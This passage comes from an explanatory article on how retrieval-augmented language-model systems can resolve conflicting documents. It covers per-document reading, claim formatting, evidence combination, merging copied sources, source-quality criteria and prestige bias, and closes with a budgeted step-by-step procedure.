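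The researchers compared MADAM-RAG with joining all the documents into one prompt, using three datasets. In FaithEval, the documents conflict, but each question has one right answer. AmbigDocs has questions with several right answers, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, because the name could refer to the basketball player or the professor. RAMDocs combines ambiguity with wrong and irrelevant documents. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the joined prompt first and MADAM-RAG second.

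| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

The gains are large on FaithEval but much smaller on RAMDocs, which is closest to a messy web search. Llama's gain there is nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model might handle a joined prompt better.

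With Llama on FaithEval, about two thirds of the total accuracy gain came from one round of separate reading and aggregation, before any debate, and accuracy after that round was 37.8%. For five documents, one round takes six calls and three rounds take up to 18. The first round processes each document only once, so it needs about as many document tokens as a joined prompt.

Reading documents separately doesn't protect a system from several wrong documents. When Wang and colleagues added one to three documents supporting the same false answer, accuracy fell by 46% with all documents joined in one prompt. MADAM-RAG, which reads them separately, remained more accurate, but its accuracy also fell.

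Giving each document to a separate copy of the model can also fail on questions that need facts from two documents. Suppose the question is how long the footbridge was closed, and the blog gives the closing date while the report gives the reopening date. A copy that has only one of them may report that it found no answer. Asking each copy for relevant facts instead of a final answer should reduce this problem.

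Order can still affect the result when the aggregator reads the separate answers in sequence. Running the aggregator again with the answers in reverse order checks for this, and it takes little compute because the answers are much shorter than the documents.

### One format for every claim

The software can also use the notes to remove differences in format. If the travel site gives the date in a sentence and the report gives it in a table, the software can present both the same way. A useful record might be a plain sentence, such as "According to the county engineer's report, the bridge reopened in 2021", followed by the exact quotation, its page number and the publication date.

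Plain sentences are probably safer than tables or JSON. Models favor prose, and Zerhoudi and colleagues got lower accuracy with JSON. The quotation lets software check that the words appear in the document. That check doesn't prove that the model interpreted them correctly, so for a table, the record should also include the headings.

The evidence for matching formats is indirect, because Liu and colleagues measured whether models mentioned both claims, not whether they chose the right one. Matching formats also can't repair text that was damaged during extraction, so any conversion should start from the best available copy of the document.

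*EvidentialRAG* (2026) takes the idea further by using a small model to extract candidate claims from each chunk and represent the chunk's support for them numerically, as a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution can express both which claim the evidence favours and how strong that evidence is. The software then combines the chunks and measures how much they conflict. It answers directly if they agree, explains any disagreement that matters, and abstains if the evidence can't support an answer.

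*EvidentialRAG* bases its combination step on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. In the standard version, the conflict between two sources is

$$K = \sum_{a \neq b} m_1(a)\,m_2(b)$$

where *m*₁(*a*) is the support that the first source gives to claim *a*, and *m*₂(*b*) is the support that the second gives to an incompatible claim *b*. If the travel site gives 0.6 to 2019 and the report gives 0.7 to 2021, with the rest of each uncommitted, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A system could explain the disagreement whenever *K* passes some threshold.

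Making this decision in software has an advantage over letting the model abstain. When Schuster and colleagues offered a "can't be answered" option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 5%, even when the sources' names were the only basis for choosing between the two claims.

### Merging copies of the same claim

Standard Dempster–Shafer combination treats sources as independent. If two pages each support the answer 2019 with a weight of 0.6, their combined support is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, even if one copied the other. Schuster and colleagues' tests with repeated tables showed that language models make a similar mistake, so copies should be merged before the evidence is weighed.

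A sensible procedure is to group records that make the same claim, look for signs of a shared origin and keep one record per origin. Near-identical wording, the same unusual error or a link to the same earlier page suggests copying. The merged record should still name every publisher and give the original source if the software can find it. This adds little computation because simple text comparison can find most exact copies without a model call.

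In the closest test, Schuster and colleagues merged two users' identical tables into one, which removed most of the effect of repetition. But the two users were different people, so merging reduced the influence of what could have been real agreement. A developer should therefore merge pages that copied each other, but keep separate records for a blogger and an engineer who each checked the date. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing duplicates without considering their source, since that could keep a forum post and discard the government record it quotes.

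### Opening the original document

If a page summarises another document, the system should try to open the original before it settles on an answer. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of this step, so the advice is inferred from the losses at earlier stages. An agent may skip the engineer's PDF because of its snippet, or extraction may drop the date.

For the bridge question, the agent would follow any link from the travel site or the blog to the inspection report, and search the report for both "reopened" and "returned to service". If the extracted table lacks headings, the software should try another extraction tool or give an image of the page to a model that can read images. If the agent still can't get the date, it should record that the report was unreadable, rather than that the report contains no date.

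Long PDFs use many tokens, so it makes sense to fetch only the relevant pages, and only when the claim could change the answer. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. An original source can also be wrong. An engineer's report might give the planned reopening date for a bridge, while a blogger was there on the day it opened.

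### Written criteria for sources

Once the claims are side by side, the model needs a basis for choosing between them, such as source quality. Anthropic gave its research system instructions about source quality but published no measurement of how much they helped. It did use a language model to grade the system's outputs, partly on whether they used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. A similar grader could be used to compare answers to the same questions written with and without the instructions.

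Other researchers have written similar criteria. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) prompts the model to consider recency, reliability and coherence, and to address any conflict explicitly. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates web pages cited by AI systems on eight measures, including relevance, accuracy, objectivity, freshness, accountability and clarity. These ratings describe the quality of the cited pages, so they don't show that giving a model the criteria would improve its choice of sources.

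Criteria work best when they depend on facts that someone could check. If a criterion uses a general word like "authoritative", the model falls back on whatever it associates with authority.

| Criterion | A question that can be checked | A shortcut to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Was the author in a position to know the date? | Choosing the best-known name |
| Date | When did the author record the information? | Choosing the newest page |
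| Primary status | Does the document record the event or repeat another source? | Choosing the page that looks official |
| Method | How did the author establish the date? | Choosing the most technical language |

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prestige affects which papers models recommend. Eight models each recommended one of ten computer-science papers for a research question. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts fixed and swapped the authors, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers.

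The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. Jinadu and colleagues count every change as bias, but the models ran at their default settings, so some changes were probably decoding noise. Noise alone doesn't explain the results, because the changes moved towards more prestigious papers more often than expected by chance. In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the strongest influence and the authors' institutions had almost none.

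Telling models to ignore prestige sometimes increased its effect. A mild instruction to judge only the technical contribution, and not fame, institutions, h-indices (a measure of how often other papers cite an author's work) or citation counts, reduced the changes in most of the open models but increased them in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction didn't mention venues, so models may have relied on them more, but the experiment didn't test this. Instructions against prestige also reduced mentions of it in the models' justifications much more than they reduced its effect on their choices, so a developer who checked only the justifications would overestimate how well the instructions worked.

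Prestige can be some evidence of quality, since a good journal rejects many weak papers. But *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that prestige affected simulated peer reviews even when the manuscripts were identical, and argues that in such cases it signals status rather than the paper's quality. An instruction to prefer "reputable authors" could have the same effect. For example, a model might choose a national newspaper's short summary of a bridge's condition over a report by the unknown engineer who inspected it.

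A criterion about method has a similar weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models estimated a number from four sources, one of which disagreed with the rest. The preference score measures how far the estimate moved towards that source:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the dissenting source's figure and *c* is the average of the others. If the others average 82%, the dissenting source gives 49% and the model answers 60%, the score is 22/33, or 0.67. The table shows scores before and after the researchers gave models a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for.

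| Model | Source with impossible statistics | Source with valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism. That seems too strong, because the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones for the first three models. For Opus, the gap between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22. But the valid statistics lost influence too, and both kinds gained influence on Qwen. A real developer also wouldn't know in advance which errors to list.

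The models were better at finding these flaws when they reviewed one source alone. Opus identified an impossibly narrow confidence interval every time in one business example, but found a subtler error in a marketing example only 15% of the time. It therefore makes sense for a model to read each document separately and check its methods then. The model should name the specific flaw and show the calculation behind it, because all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

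A developer can test any written criterion by keeping the documents' contents fixed, swapping the publishers' names and counting how often the model's choice follows the name. If the count is higher with the criterion than without it, the criterion has probably introduced a new bias. For a criterion about authorship, the swap should keep the author's role the same, for example by replacing one county engineer with another from a more famous county.

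### A procedure for a limited budget

The steps below are in the order they should be done. The first is for a developer and needs repeating only when the model or prompt changes. The others apply to each question.

1. Run a swap test on at least 100 questions with conflicting documents, and repeat a sample of them in the same order. Several studies have tested this way of detecting order effects. The number of questions is a rough minimum based on the example above.
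2. Merge copied pages, keeping the publishers' names and any independent confirmation. Schuster and colleagues' experiment supports merging, but detecting copies on the real web is reasoned advice.
3. Open the original document if a summary's claim could decide the answer. This is reasoned advice.
4. Read each document alone, once, and write down its relevant claims with exact quotations. Wang and colleagues tested separate reading on 2024 models. Using one plain format for the notes is reasoned advice.
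5. If the claims agree, answer and stop. This is reasoned advice, and it saves money only if the earlier steps have removed copies.
6. If they conflict, compare the sources on authorship, date, primary status and method. This is reasoned advice, since Anthropic's report of an improvement has no published figures, and the tests of prompts about prestige and statistics had mixed results.
7. Combine the notes again in reverse order. The swap detects an order effect in the same way as the first step, but applying it to notes instead of documents is reasoned advice.
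8. If the answer changes, look for another independent source or tell the user about the disagreement. This is reasoned advice. Two votes can't break the tie.
9. Use five or more shuffles only for ranking long lists, or when a mistake would be expensive. Tang and colleagues tested this for ranking with 2023 models, and its value for answering questions from retrieved documents is less certain.

For the four bridge pages, this takes four calls to read the pages, one to combine the notes, and one to combine them again in reverse order. A developer limited to two calls could skip the separate reading and give the model the full documents twice, the second time in reverse order.

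A model can merge copies, open originals and compare sources within a single conversation, but it can't run a fair swap test there because its first answer stays in the context and may influence the second. The second run needs a fresh context with the documents in the new order.
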